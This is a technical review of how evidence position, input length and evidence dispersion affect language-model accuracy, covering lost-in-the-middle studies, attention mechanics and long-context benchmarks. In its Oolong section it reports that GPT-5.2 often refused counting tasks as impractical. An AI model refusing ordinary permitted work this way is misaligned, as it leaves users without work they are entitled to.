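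Training can change the curve too. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Make Position Uninformative*, began with Vicuna-7B and with Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which did worst in the middle. They fine-tuned each model on about 2,300 examples, with the answer document in a random place among 20 and the distractors shuffled. The model learned to give the answer it had given when it read the answer document alone. On 735 questions that Ma and colleagues had kept aside, Vicuna scored as follows:

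| Vicuna-7B | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
| After | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

The dip in the middle is gone, but accuracy now rises towards the end, so the gap between the best and worst positions has barely changed (11.3 points before, 10.6 after). Because the gap is a poor measure of this improvement, Ma and colleagues prefer worst-position accuracy, the lowest score at any position, which rose from 46.7% to 55.1%. It is also more useful to the reviewer, who can't control where the email appears.

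*LongCrafter* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. When trained on one dataset, both models found the evidence almost every time at all five positions tested. With other training datasets, accuracy fell as the evidence was placed later in the context, to as low as 40% for Qwen.

### Larger and newer models

The small models in these studies are cheap to test, and they are over-represented for that reason. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, cover a much wider range, up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. They put the answer document in five positions among 20 and asked 500 questions in each of four languages: English, Chinese, Arabic and Spanish. These are the gaps between best and worst positions, in percentage points, with extended reasoning switched off:

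| Model | English | Largest gap in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 9.8 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 6.2 (Spanish) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 4.5 (Arabic) |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 5.5 (Arabic) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 6.3 (Arabic) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 6.2 (Arabic) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 (Chinese and Spanish) |

By the calculation above, the large models' English gaps are about what chance alone would produce. Li and colleagues report a U shape in most models, which suggests that position does have a small effect, but it would seldom decide whether a user can rely on an answer. The Arabic gaps of around 6 points are harder to attribute to chance. The curves were more even when the DeepSeek models wrote out long reasoning before answering.

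The test was fairly easy in one respect, because Li and colleagues drew their distractors at random and most would have been about unrelated topics. In the supplier file, by contrast, dozens of emails may mention pumps and deadlines. The test inputs were also short, at 20 documents.

In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a Google study, McKinnon (2025) tested much longer inputs. He inserted 20 invented exchanges into the transcript of the television series *Friends*, including one revealing that Joey had signed up for banjo lessons. With extended reasoning switched off, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered all 26 questions about them at every length tested, up to 92% of its million-token limit.

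This is good evidence that the model has no large blind spot for simple facts. It can't rule out the effect, because each position had only one or two questions, and 26 correct answers out of 26 are compatible with a true accuracy of about 89%. McKinnon also notes that the inserted facts were unrelated to each other and that nothing in the transcript competed with them.

Few position tests cover models released since July 2026. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) includes one, on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which *RealCLI* (2026) dates to that month. The test put the same short piece of evidence in four places among neutral material and compared the probabilities each model stated. Claude Opus 5's stated probability moved less when the evidence came first than when it came later. The test detected no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. Position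 can therefore still affect how much weight a leading model gives to evidence, even if it no longer affects whether the model can find that evidence.

Testing on million-token inputs also has a gap. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) point out in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that the technical report on Kimi K3, which has a million-token window, gives benchmark scores at that length but no accuracy by position. A good average score could therefore hide low accuracy in one part of the input.

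Several other recent studies compare accuracy by position without moving the same evidence to different positions, and their results are easy to misread. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports a "real and large" effect in patient records, but accuracy averaged only 2 points lower when the answer was in the middle of the record than when it was elsewhere. Accuracy was 59.5% when the answer was 20–30% of the way through the record and 37.6% when it was 70–80% of the way through, but these are the best and worst of ten groups, and their 95% intervals overlap.

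In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, most models did best at restoring a missing sentence when it came from the middle of a document. This is probably because opening and closing sentences resemble each other, not because of how the models use position. *StepBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash spotted an incorrect step in a procedure 77% of the time when it came last and 65% when it came first. It noticed a missing step most often when the step came from the middle. The procedures also differed between positions, so none of these results can separate the effect of position from that of content.

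The effect of position is therefore well established for questions that a single fact answers, both in models of up to about 14 billion parameters and in older models of various sizes. It ranges from a few points to about 20, and its shape differs from model to model. Large recent models show little of it in English on short inputs, and the one test near a million tokens found none. The evidence for this is weaker for other languages and for files full of similar documents.

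### Questions that need several facts

A sweep is harder to run when the answer needs several pieces of evidence, because each piece has its own position. With 630 questions and five positions, a sweep of one piece takes 3,150 runs. The supplier question has four pieces, which can occupy five positions in 120 ways, so a full sweep of 630 such questions would take 75,600 runs. Researchers therefore test only a few arrangements. They may move all the pieces together, as Veseli and colleagues did, or move one and leave the others in place. The distance between the pieces may also matter.

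According to *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the main benchmarks for reasoning over long inputs use natural documents and don't control where the evidence appears. An average score on such a benchmark can't show whether position matters, and two benchmarks may give different results because their evidence tends to appear in different places.

The evidence is divided. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) extended the original question to answers that need several facts, and Rizwan and colleagues cite work of this kind as showing that the U-shaped pattern persists. But *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) detected no such effect in 11 model configurations when prompts contained ten items, several of them relevant. Scattering the relevant items was no better than keeping them together. Those prompts had only 2,000–3,000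 tokens, and the test could easily have missed a small loss. A further trial with 30 items suggested that burying the relevant ones starts to hurt performance as prompts grow.

Zehle and Aßenmacher's second experiment shows that a model can find single facts about equally well at any position and still struggle to combine two. They gave the same two models questions that require two facts hidden in unrelated text. As that text grew from nothing to 8,000 tokens, Qwen's accuracy fell from 68% to 25% and Llama's from 35% to 12%. They then applied the correction that had nearly removed Llama's position effect for single facts. It didn't help Llama with two facts (11%), but it raised Qwen's accuracy to 38%, even though it had barely changed how Qwen's accuracy on single facts varied with position.

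So the correction that evened out Llama's use of single facts did not improve its ability to combine two of them. The experiment didn't vary the positions of the two facts and covered only two small models, so it doesn't show how large the position effect is for such questions. The reviewer can test this by moving the email to a few different places in the file and checking whether the model still applies the condition about sealed crates.

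## Why position and length affect what a model uses

Researchers have proposed four main causes for these losses: the causal mask, the way models encode distance, the limited attention that all tokens share, and the texts models learn from. These causes call for different remedies. If distance is the problem, the reviewer should move the email about sealed crates closer to her question. If the amount of text is the problem, removing the invoices would help more.

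### The causal mask and residual connections

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in an eight-token input, all eight tokens can attend to token 1, but only tokens 7 and 8 can attend to token 7. From the second layer on, the last token also attends to tokens that already contain information from token 1, so token 1 influences it both directly and through those tokens. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, 2025) proved that in a model built from attention alone, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100% as layers are added. After t layers, token j's share is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C and ε are constants between zero and one.

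Residual connections are a large part of why trained models don't collapse onto the first token like this. A layer with a residual connection adds its attention output to its input instead of replacing the input, so each token keeps some of its own content.

A case with eight tokens and two layers is enough to show the effect. An untrained model's queries and keys are random, so each token spreads its attention about evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. Suppose each layer averages its input with its attention output, half and half. If M is the matrix whose row i has 1/i in its first i places and zeros after them, and I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, then two layers give

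(½I + ½M)² = ¼(I + 2M + M²)

The last row shows how much each token contributes to token 8, from which the model predicts the next token. The terms for token 1 are 0 from I, 2/8 from 2M, and (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8)/8, or 0.340, from M². A quarter of their sum is 0.147. The second row of the table leaves out the residual connections and uses M² alone.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
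| With residual connections | 0.147 | 0.116 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.082 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.316 |
| Attention only | 0.340 | 0.215 | 0.152 | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.016 |

So before any training, the two ends have more influence than the tokens between them. But the U is lopsided. Token 7 has the lowest value, and only the last token gains much from the residual connections. In a real prompt, that token is usually part of the question or a formatting marker, so this calculation can't explain why models do well with evidence in the last document, hundreds of tokens earlier.

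The result also depends on the half-and-half mixture. After 24 such layers, token 1's share would be 99.4% and token 8's about one in a million. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the mixture separately for each layer of trained models. They compared each token's predicted influence with a measurement based on how much a small change to the token alters the model's next prediction. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, making the two profiles match would require shifting the influence by an average of 9% of the input's length, compared with 62% for the attention-only theory. When they made attention stronger or weaker in six models, the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. However, the main comparisons used inputs of only 256 tokens, and they leave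 the link to retrieval accuracy for future work.

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) measured how much each input position influenced the output of an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, on inputs of 2,048 tokens. Influence was U-shaped, with the lowest values in the middle, and removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference. The highest influence was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times the lowest in the trained version. Chowdhury concludes that standard training does not overcome the bias, but does not claim that this measure shows how accurately a model retrieves facts. A model could show low average influence from the middle because it made little use of that part of most texts, yet still find the one relevant sentence there when asked.

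The mathematics doesn't guarantee a U shape either. Huan and Yuan (2026) state in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* that masks and residual connections produce one only under further conditions. For example, the start has an advantage only if the contributions of different layers and texts don't cancel out.

### Rotary encodings and distance

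Rotary encoding splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. In the notation of Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, slightly rearranged, the match between a query and a key that are m tokens apart is

score(m) = Σ aₙ cos(m ωₙ + φₙ)

Here ωₙ is the rotation speed of pair n, and aₙ and φₙ depend on the content of the two tokens. In a typical setup with 64 pairs, the fastest pair makes more than 5,000 full turns over 32,768 tokens, and the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

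When two tokens match perfectly at distance zero, every cosine equals 1. As the distance grows, the cosines of the fast pairs swing between positive and negative and roughly cancel out on average. In the same setup, 43 of the 64 pairs have made less than a quarter turn at a distance of 100 tokens, 21 at 10,000 and only 10 at 100,000. The match score therefore falls and becomes noisier. An equal drop in all scores would matter less, but *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives that the gap between the scores of similar and random tokens shrinks with distance. It also reports that a model with badly chosen rotation speeds can lose the ability to retrieve distant information and still predict the next word accurately.

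The fast pairs can't just be removed, because the model needs them to tell neighbouring positions apart and so work out which item comes directly after another. Wu, Du and Peng describe a trade-off, since too much weight on these pairs means that a change of distance alone can make an irrelevant word outscore a relevant one. They adjusted the fast pairs in selected attention heads (parallel look-ups within a layer) without retraining, and report gains of up to 20 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 25 for Llama-3.1-8B.

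Those gains are probably too high, since they come from the best of several adjustments, chosen using the same questions that produced the scores. In about a third of the 49 task settings, even the best adjustment didn't help. But the experiment changed only the fast pairs, so it is fairly direct evidence that rotary encoding limits some trained models.

The effect is probably small at moderate distances, because models can rely on the slow pairs. Wu and colleagues show that the decline from those pairs is gradual, since the pairs turn by only about a ten-thousandth of a radian per token. Across many layers, the mask's bias towards the start also counteracts the effect. Chowdhury's finding that rotary encoding makes no difference before training is not evidence about its effect in trained models, because rotating random queries and keys produces other random queries and keys.

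### Dilution and attention sinks

Attention weights always add up to one, so every extra token takes a little weight from the others. If one relevant token scores s above each of the other N − 1 tokens, its share is

share = e^s / (e^s + N − 1)

With a lead of 10, the token gets 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the token needs a lead of about ln N to keep half of the attention. This lead is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million, so each tenfold increase in length raises it by only 2.3.

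In real inputs, unlike in this formula, irrelevant tokens have different scores. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved that if m distractor tokens score within Δ of the relevant token, the relevant token's share of attention is at most 1/(1 + m e^(−Δ)). In the supplier file, 100 tokens from similar emails that score 2 lower would limit that share to at most about 7%. A million tokens that score 20 lower would leave it at 99.8%. A short file full of near-duplicates can therefore be harder than a very long one about other subjects.

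Pieces of evidence also compete with each other for attention. If one token among 1,000 has an attention score 10 higher than the rest before the softmax, it gets about 96% of that head's attention, but if four tokens have that lead, each gets only about 25%.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of dilution from that of distance. The researchers trained a small model to name the document that answers a query, and gave every document the same position numbers so that adding documents did not increase any document's distance from the query. On HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell from 97% with 500 documents to 0.5% with 10,000, or about a million tokens. When the later layers could attend to only the 256 most promising documents, accuracy with 10,000 documents was 78.5%, close to the 79.5% of a conventional search system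 built on the same base model. When the attention scores were multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents, accuracy with 10,000 documents was 56.8%.

On another question set, they measured how much of one layer's attention output came from the right document. That share fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew, while the total output shrank by only about a third, so material from other documents had replaced the evidence. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 95% to 16% on the same set, but this is weaker evidence of dilution because the search system also fell to about 20%. The larger collection contained more documents easily confused with the right one.

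Larger models can avoid part of this problem. They have many heads, and one that specialises in a certain kind of match can score the evidence far above other tokens. A later layer can then work from the result without searching the whole input again. Written reasoning can help in the same way once the model has restated the evidence, although Bansal and colleagues show that a reasoning token carries little of the evidence if it gives the evidence little attention. Some designs avoid the formula. The method in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so k equally relevant tokens can keep 1/k each at any length. However, Rizwan and colleagues note that each layer adds to a running sum, so in a deep model an early layer's contribution can become a shrinking fraction of what later layers receive.

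Dilution also interacts with attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention without being relevant. The usual sink is the first token, which every other token can attend to. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that its values are unusually small, so a head can put weight there without adding much to the result. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that the sink is useful because it stops the model from mixing tokens together too much. But if a sink takes half the attention, only half is left for all the other tokens, including the evidence.

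### What models practise in training

During training, models see far more pairs of tokens that are close together than pairs that are far apart. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* that a text of L tokens contains L − i pairs at distance i. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair at the longest distance. Real collections are more uneven because many texts are short. In one widely used collection, cut into pieces of at most 2,048 tokens, less than 5% of pairs were 1,536 or more tokens apart.

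An and colleagues trained two models with context windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The distance over which each model could retrieve hidden numbers depended much more on how often that distance occurred in training than on the size of its window. They also found that most failures in 13 open models occurred when the numbers were in the first third of the input, furthest from the question. The causal mask should favour that part, so limited training on long distances explains these failures better than the mask does.

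These counts probably overstate how much useful training models get. A model learns to link two tokens 1,500 positions apart only if one helps predict the other. Answering a question from several scattered pieces of evidence requires several such links at once, and few ordinary texts contain passages where making several at once helps prediction.

Training can also create a U shape. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. Models that had to repeat the whole list tended to begin with the first items, while those that had to repeat only the last few favoured the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks showed a U-shaped curve. Llama-3.2 1B recalled nearly everything but started from both ends of the list.

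They also tested where the advantage of the start comes from. It was absent in T5, whose input tokens can look up later tokens as well as earlier ones, and it disappeared when they disrupted the attention sinks in the other models. These results link the mask, the sinks and the training task, at least in small models. Wu and colleagues similarly found that a two-layer network showed a U shape only when the answers in its training data were always at the start or the end.

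### Weighing the causes

The architectural theories explain why a model might begin with a bias, but they don't show that it must keep that bias after training. An untrained model can't answer questions, and training changes the scores that determine where attention goes. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B both have causal masks, residual connections and rotary encodings, yet Zehle and Aßenmacher measured differently shaped curves for them. Ma and colleagues removed Vicuna-7B's dip in the middle by fine-tuning the model, without changing its mask. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that further training on long texts reduced the same problem in Hunyuan-A13B.

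The near-flat English results for large models, and McKinnon's perfect score with Gemini 2.5 Flash near a million tokens, suggest that training can overcome much of the bias when a model has to find a single, distinctive fact. They are weaker evidence about files full of similar documents, where dilution should be worst, or about answers that need several pieces of evidence.

Distance and dilution both seem to affect smaller models. Du and colleagues found that longer inputs hurt performance even when the filler was masked, which removes dilution. Performance also fell when they put blank tokens before the evidence and the question, which keeps those two close together. The blank tokens also move the question further from the first token, so a disrupted attention sink could explain part of that second loss. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) identifies the sink token as the point of failure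 when inputs exceed the length a model was trained on.

A better experiment would change one cause at a time in the same open model. This is possible because the software can assign position numbers independently of the order of the text.

| Change | What stays the same | Cause it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add documents, all with the same position numbers | Distance to the question | Dilution |
| Leave a growing gap in the numbering before the question | Text and its order | Rotary encoding |
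| Give all documents the same numbers and move the evidence from first to last | Distance and amount of text | Causal mask |
| Train one copy on evidence spread evenly and another on evidence at the ends | Architecture | Training data |

Unusual numbering could lower accuracy simply because it is unfamiliar, so the tester should first train the model briefly on each numbering scheme. Each test should include questions that need one fact and questions that need two. If the copy trained on evenly spread evidence still did worse with evidence in the middle, that would greatly strengthen the case for an architectural limit.

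## Testing answers that need many scattered pieces

The supplier question needs four pieces of evidence. A lawyer who asks how often a client complained in ten years of letters may need hundreds, and no search term will find them all. Tests of this ability differ in how many pieces an answer needs, how far apart the pieces are, and how much work remains once the model has found them. Leading models get nearly everything right on some of these tests and fail more than half of the tasks on others, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the test requires.

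### Telling near-identical items apart

In OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, for instance for a poem about rivers. The hardest version contains eight such poems among other writing of the same kind. The final question asks for one of them by number, such as the sixth. OpenAI published these scores for the eight-item version in September 2026:

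| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |

Each figure is the model's best at any level of reasoning effort, so a user on a lower setting may see worse results.

This search is much harder than finding McKinnon's banjo lessons in the *Friends* transcript, where nothing could be confused with the inserted facts. Here the distractors come from the same source as the target, and a model that matches only on topic will find eight candidates. But once the model finds the right poem, it only has to copy it. It needs to know how many of the other seven came before the target, but their content doesn't affect the answer. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) describes the task as basic counting rather than reasoning.

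A model with a near-perfect score could probably reproduce the delivery clause from the sixth of a contract's eight drafts, but it might not notice that an email overrides that clause. A model is also less likely to find everything when an answer needs several items. If it has a 73.8% chance of finding each item, and the chances are independent, it will find all the items for a four-item answer only about 30% of the time.

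### Following links through a list

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the input with a list of one-way links between nodes with meaningless random names. A typical question gives one node and asks which others can be reached from it in exactly three steps. The usual procedure is breadth-first search, which finds every node one step away before moving on to the second step.

Suppose every node links to three others and no two paths meet. The model needs 3 lines of the list for the first step, 9 for the second and 27 for the third, a total of 39 lines scattered through the input. Until it has found the first three, it can't tell which of the remaining lines matter. If it misses one of those three, it loses 9 of the 27 correct answers. GraphWalks therefore tests how well a model combines evidence, because no single line contains the answer and each step depends on the one before.

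Current scores are hard to find. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 lists only ProgramBench, a programming test, under its long-context heading. A secondhand summary of Anthropic's earlier results reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4% on breadth-first search at a million tokens, against 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. If those figures are right, this task was still some way from solved at a million tokens, where GPT-6 Astra makes few mistakes on MRCR, although the two results come from different models.

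The links in GraphWalks all have the same form, and a short program could follow them without error. A high score would justify trusting a model to trace a chain of explicit references, such as a clause that cites a schedule that cites an annex. But a model that does well on GraphWalks could still fail to connect the photograph of the open pallets to the email, because the photograph contains no explicit references.

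### Counting across the whole input

Some questions need almost every line of the input. Bertsch and colleagues built half of their benchmark, Oolong, from ordinary classification data, such as text messages that are either spam or not. The model reads many messages, sometimes thousands, each with a date and a user number but no label. It then has to answer questions such as how many are spam or whether spam became more common after a certain date. The messages are easy to classify one by one, and the researchers removed the few that two other models both got wrong.

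The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons for four or five hours an episode. One question asks for the total number of dice rolls in an episode, which fans had already counted by hand. When models had to answer 100 of these questions from memory, without the transcripts, the best single run got six right.

The best model in the study was Gemini 3 Pro. These are its scores and those of two others, on inputs of different lengths in tokens:

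| Model | Messages, 8,000 | Messages, 128,000 | Transcripts, 55,000 | Transcripts, 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Bertsch and colleagues then checked whether the models were misclassifying messages or failing to add them up. They reran four models with the correct label beside each message, so the models only had to select the relevant messages and count them. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger on longer inputs. Most of the loss therefore comes from selecting and counting messages rather than classifying them.

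On counting questions, part of the fall in scores with length comes from the marking rule. The mark is 0.75 to the power of the error, so a model that is always off by one scores 75% and a model that is off by ten scores about 6%. The mark doesn't depend on the size of the total, so the same percentage error loses more marks on longer inputs. Suppose a model counts perfectly and labels 99% of messages correctly, with mistakes equally likely in either direction. On an input of 8,000 tokens, which holds about 150 messages of typical length, it would score about 80% on counting questions. At 128,000 tokens, or about 2,400 messages, its count would be off by about four on average and it would score about 43%. Yet most people who want to know how much spam they receive would be satisfied with an error of about four in a thousand.

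Models also lose marks by not answering. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the message questions, mostly because it reached its token limit while still reasoning. At 512,000 tokens that happened on only 11.8% of inputs, and Bertsch and colleagues could not explain the difference. GPT-5.2, which does very well on MRCR, scored well below the older GPT-5 on Oolong's messages because it often refused the task as impractical. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. A blank or a refusal lowers the average as much as a wrong count, but it is far less dangerous to someone who relies on the answer, because they can see that something went wrong.

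If the lawyer's model scored highly on Oolong at the length of her file, she could expect a roughly correct count of the letters that are plainly complaints. The message questions don't test whether a model can recognize a letter that is a complaint only in light of an earlier one, because each message can be classified alone. The transcript questions come closer to testing this, since players sometimes discuss one event over many turns or revise it afterwards. The models did much worse on the transcripts than on short lists of messages.

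### Sets of whole documents

Other benchmarks ask about sets of reports, papers or records. Here the model has to extract something from several documents and then compare, order or calculate. The questions in this table illustrate the kind each test uses and are not items from the tests themselves:

| Test | Kind of question | What the model has to combine |
|---|---|---|
| Loong | Which chain of citations connects these papers? | References from every paper in the chain |
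| SciTrek | Which article with more than three authors has the most references? | The author and reference counts of every article |
| CorpusQA | What was the average revenue of the firms that made a loss? | Two figures from every report, then a calculation |
| AA-LCR | Which company's profit margin grew fastest? | Figures for different years from several company reports |

In 2024, Wang, Chen and colleagues introduced Loong, which uses financial reports, legal cases and academic papers. SciTrek and CorpusQA, both from 2026, focus on counting, sorting and calculating across many documents. CorpusQA's largest collections reach 10 million tokens. Qin and colleagues tested four recent models on questions from all three, but their main results combine those questions with others and don't include a separate score for each test.

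AA-LCR has 100 questions about sets of real documents averaging about 100,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, wrote the questions so that no answer can be copied directly from the text. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 had the top score at the launch in August 2025, with 69.3%. According to the company's *AA-LCR v1.1* page, Kimi K3 now leads with 88.7%, ahead of Step 5 Preview (88.3%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (86.3%). The version number has changed since the launch, so some of the improvement may be due to corrected questions. With only 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the gaps between the top three are too small to rank them. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists AA-LCR among its legacy evaluations.

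A user can expect a model that scores near 90% to answer most specific questions about a few long reports correctly, when the answers are short and checkable. About one answer in nine will still be wrong, and the user can't tell from the score which ones.

Results are much worse when the model has to write an account of the documents instead of a short answer. In MLCR-AA, a test developed by Wisedocs, models read long, fragmented medical records and write the kind of synthesis an insurance assessor needs. A response passes only if it is complete and nothing in it contradicts the record. The highest pass rate on Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* page is 43.9%, by Claude Fable 5.2. The highest rate for completeness alone is 64.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5), and the highest for accuracy alone is 98.9% (GPT-6.2 Sol).

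If these figures all describe the same responses, they show a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was complete in 64.8% of its responses but passed in only 41.7%, so about 23% of its responses covered everything but contradicted the record somewhere. GPT-6.2 Sol almost never contradicted the record, but it isn't among the top three for pass rate. Its pass rate therefore can't be above 41.7%, and at most about 43% of its responses can have been complete. Omissions are probably harder for an assessor to catch than contradictions, because when a response only leaves things out, every sentence she checks will be true.

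The AA-LCR score alone gives little idea of this. A short question specifies what to look for, whereas a model asked for a synthesis has to decide which pieces matter. A good score on short questions is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can synthesize.

### How LURCH measures difficulty

These benchmarks differ in length, subject and marking all at once, so comparing their scores can't show what makes a question hard. LURCH, the benchmark that Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, is an attempt to separate the causes. An earlier section described its three properties in words. Two of them have simple formulas:

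scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

L is the length of the input in tokens, S is the total length of the evidence, and H is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last pieces.

An input of 100,000 tokens might contain two 500-token pieces, one starting at token 10,000 and the other at token 70,000. The pieces total 1,000 tokens (S), so the scope is 1%. They span 60,500 tokens from the start of the first to the end of the second (H), so the dispersion is 59,500 / 99,000, or 0.60. The dispersion would be 0 if the pieces were adjacent and 1 if they were at opposite ends of the input.

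The formula depends only on the amount of evidence and the distance between the outermost pieces. Adding eight pieces of the same size between the original two would lower the dispersion slightly, to 0.58, even though the model would then have to find evidence in ten places. The result is the same whether those eight are clustered or evenly spaced. Moving both of the original pieces 20,000 tokens later leaves the dispersion at 0.60, which keeps this property separate from the position effect.

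The study measures reasoning depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in a diagram of the reasoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each drew a diagram for every question. Their diagrams had the same depth for 65.6% of the questions and differed by two or more steps for only 2.8%. Two people compared the diagrams for 40 questions. One found both acceptable in nearly every case, while the other usually preferred Gemini's where the depths differed. The study uses Gemini's diagrams throughout. These disagreements make depth a rough measurement, and errors of this kind usually make an association look weaker than it is.

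#### Which questions it contains

Qin and colleagues began with 323,040 questions from existing benchmarks. They kept English questions about natural texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and removed any that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without seeing the text. The final 6,550 questions come from 17 sources, with Loong counted as three and another benchmark as four. DocFinQA, HotpotQA and SciTrek provide 71% of the questions.

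The median scope, or share of the input that is evidence, is 0.66%, which is 660 tokens in an input of 100,000. The evidence forms a single block in 11% of questions. In 35% of questions the depth is one, meaning that the model can read the answer directly from the input.

Where a benchmark didn't mark its own evidence, a model extracted passages and the software widened them to whole paragraphs or tables. The researchers then kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from that evidence alone in all three attempts. This is a sensible check that the evidence suffices, but it also removes questions that are hard to reason through even with the evidence in hand, which are probably the deepest ones. LURCH may therefore understate how much depth matters.

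#### What the four models did

GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B answered every question three times. Averaged over all four, the score was about 85%. Qin and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicts the score from length and the three properties, with allowances for the source of the question and the model that answered it. This table gives the predicted change in score, in percentage points, when one property rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile among questions from the same source and the others stay the same:

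| Property | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.1 | −3.1 to −1.2 |
| Context length | −1.7 | −2.5 to −0.8 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.6 | −2.4 to −0.9 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.1 | −1.8 to −0.4 |

All four effects are small but statistically clear. The average for depth includes zeros for sources where most questions have the same depth. In the nine sources where depth varies enough to compare, the change is −3.0 points.

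Length and dispersion also interact. Increasing length from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers performance by 2.0 points when the evidence is widely dispersed and by 1.1 when it is not. This 0.9-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern is similar for broad and narrow evidence (1.6 points against 0.8), but the data are inconclusive for depth. The paper's abstract says that performance "degrades sharply" with length when evidence is widely dispersed, which overstates a two-point loss.

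The effects also vary between models. A wider evidence scope was associated with lower scores for three models, but with a score 1.6 points higher for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Depth lowered the score of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 2.8 points and that of the larger related model by 0.7.

Questions that are demanding in several ways are harder than the table suggests. Models scored 3.6 points above the average for a question's source when both scope and dispersion were low, and 2.9 points below it when both were high. Qin and colleagues also conclude that questions moderately high on all three properties are harder than questions extreme on just one. Scores averaged 5.4 points below the source average for the first group and 2.8 below for the second, but the first group has only 164 questions, the intervals overlap, and Qin and colleagues call this part exploratory. The lowest scores, 8.0 points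 below average, were on questions with both high dispersion and high depth, 62% of which come from SciTrek. Among high-dispersion questions, models scored 6.7 points lower on those with high depth than on those with low depth. Without SciTrek, that gap shrinks to 0.8 points, so it may reflect something peculiar to counting things in scientific articles.

A question's source matters more than its scope, dispersion or depth. Source alone improved predictions of the score by 4.5% over a constant guess. Adding the three properties to a prediction that already used source, model and length improved it by a further 0.6%. Some of the difference between sources surely comes from these properties, since SciTrek's evidence is broad and scattered while HotpotQA's is narrow. But much of it must come from something else, such as how easily a model can recognise a piece of evidence as relevant.

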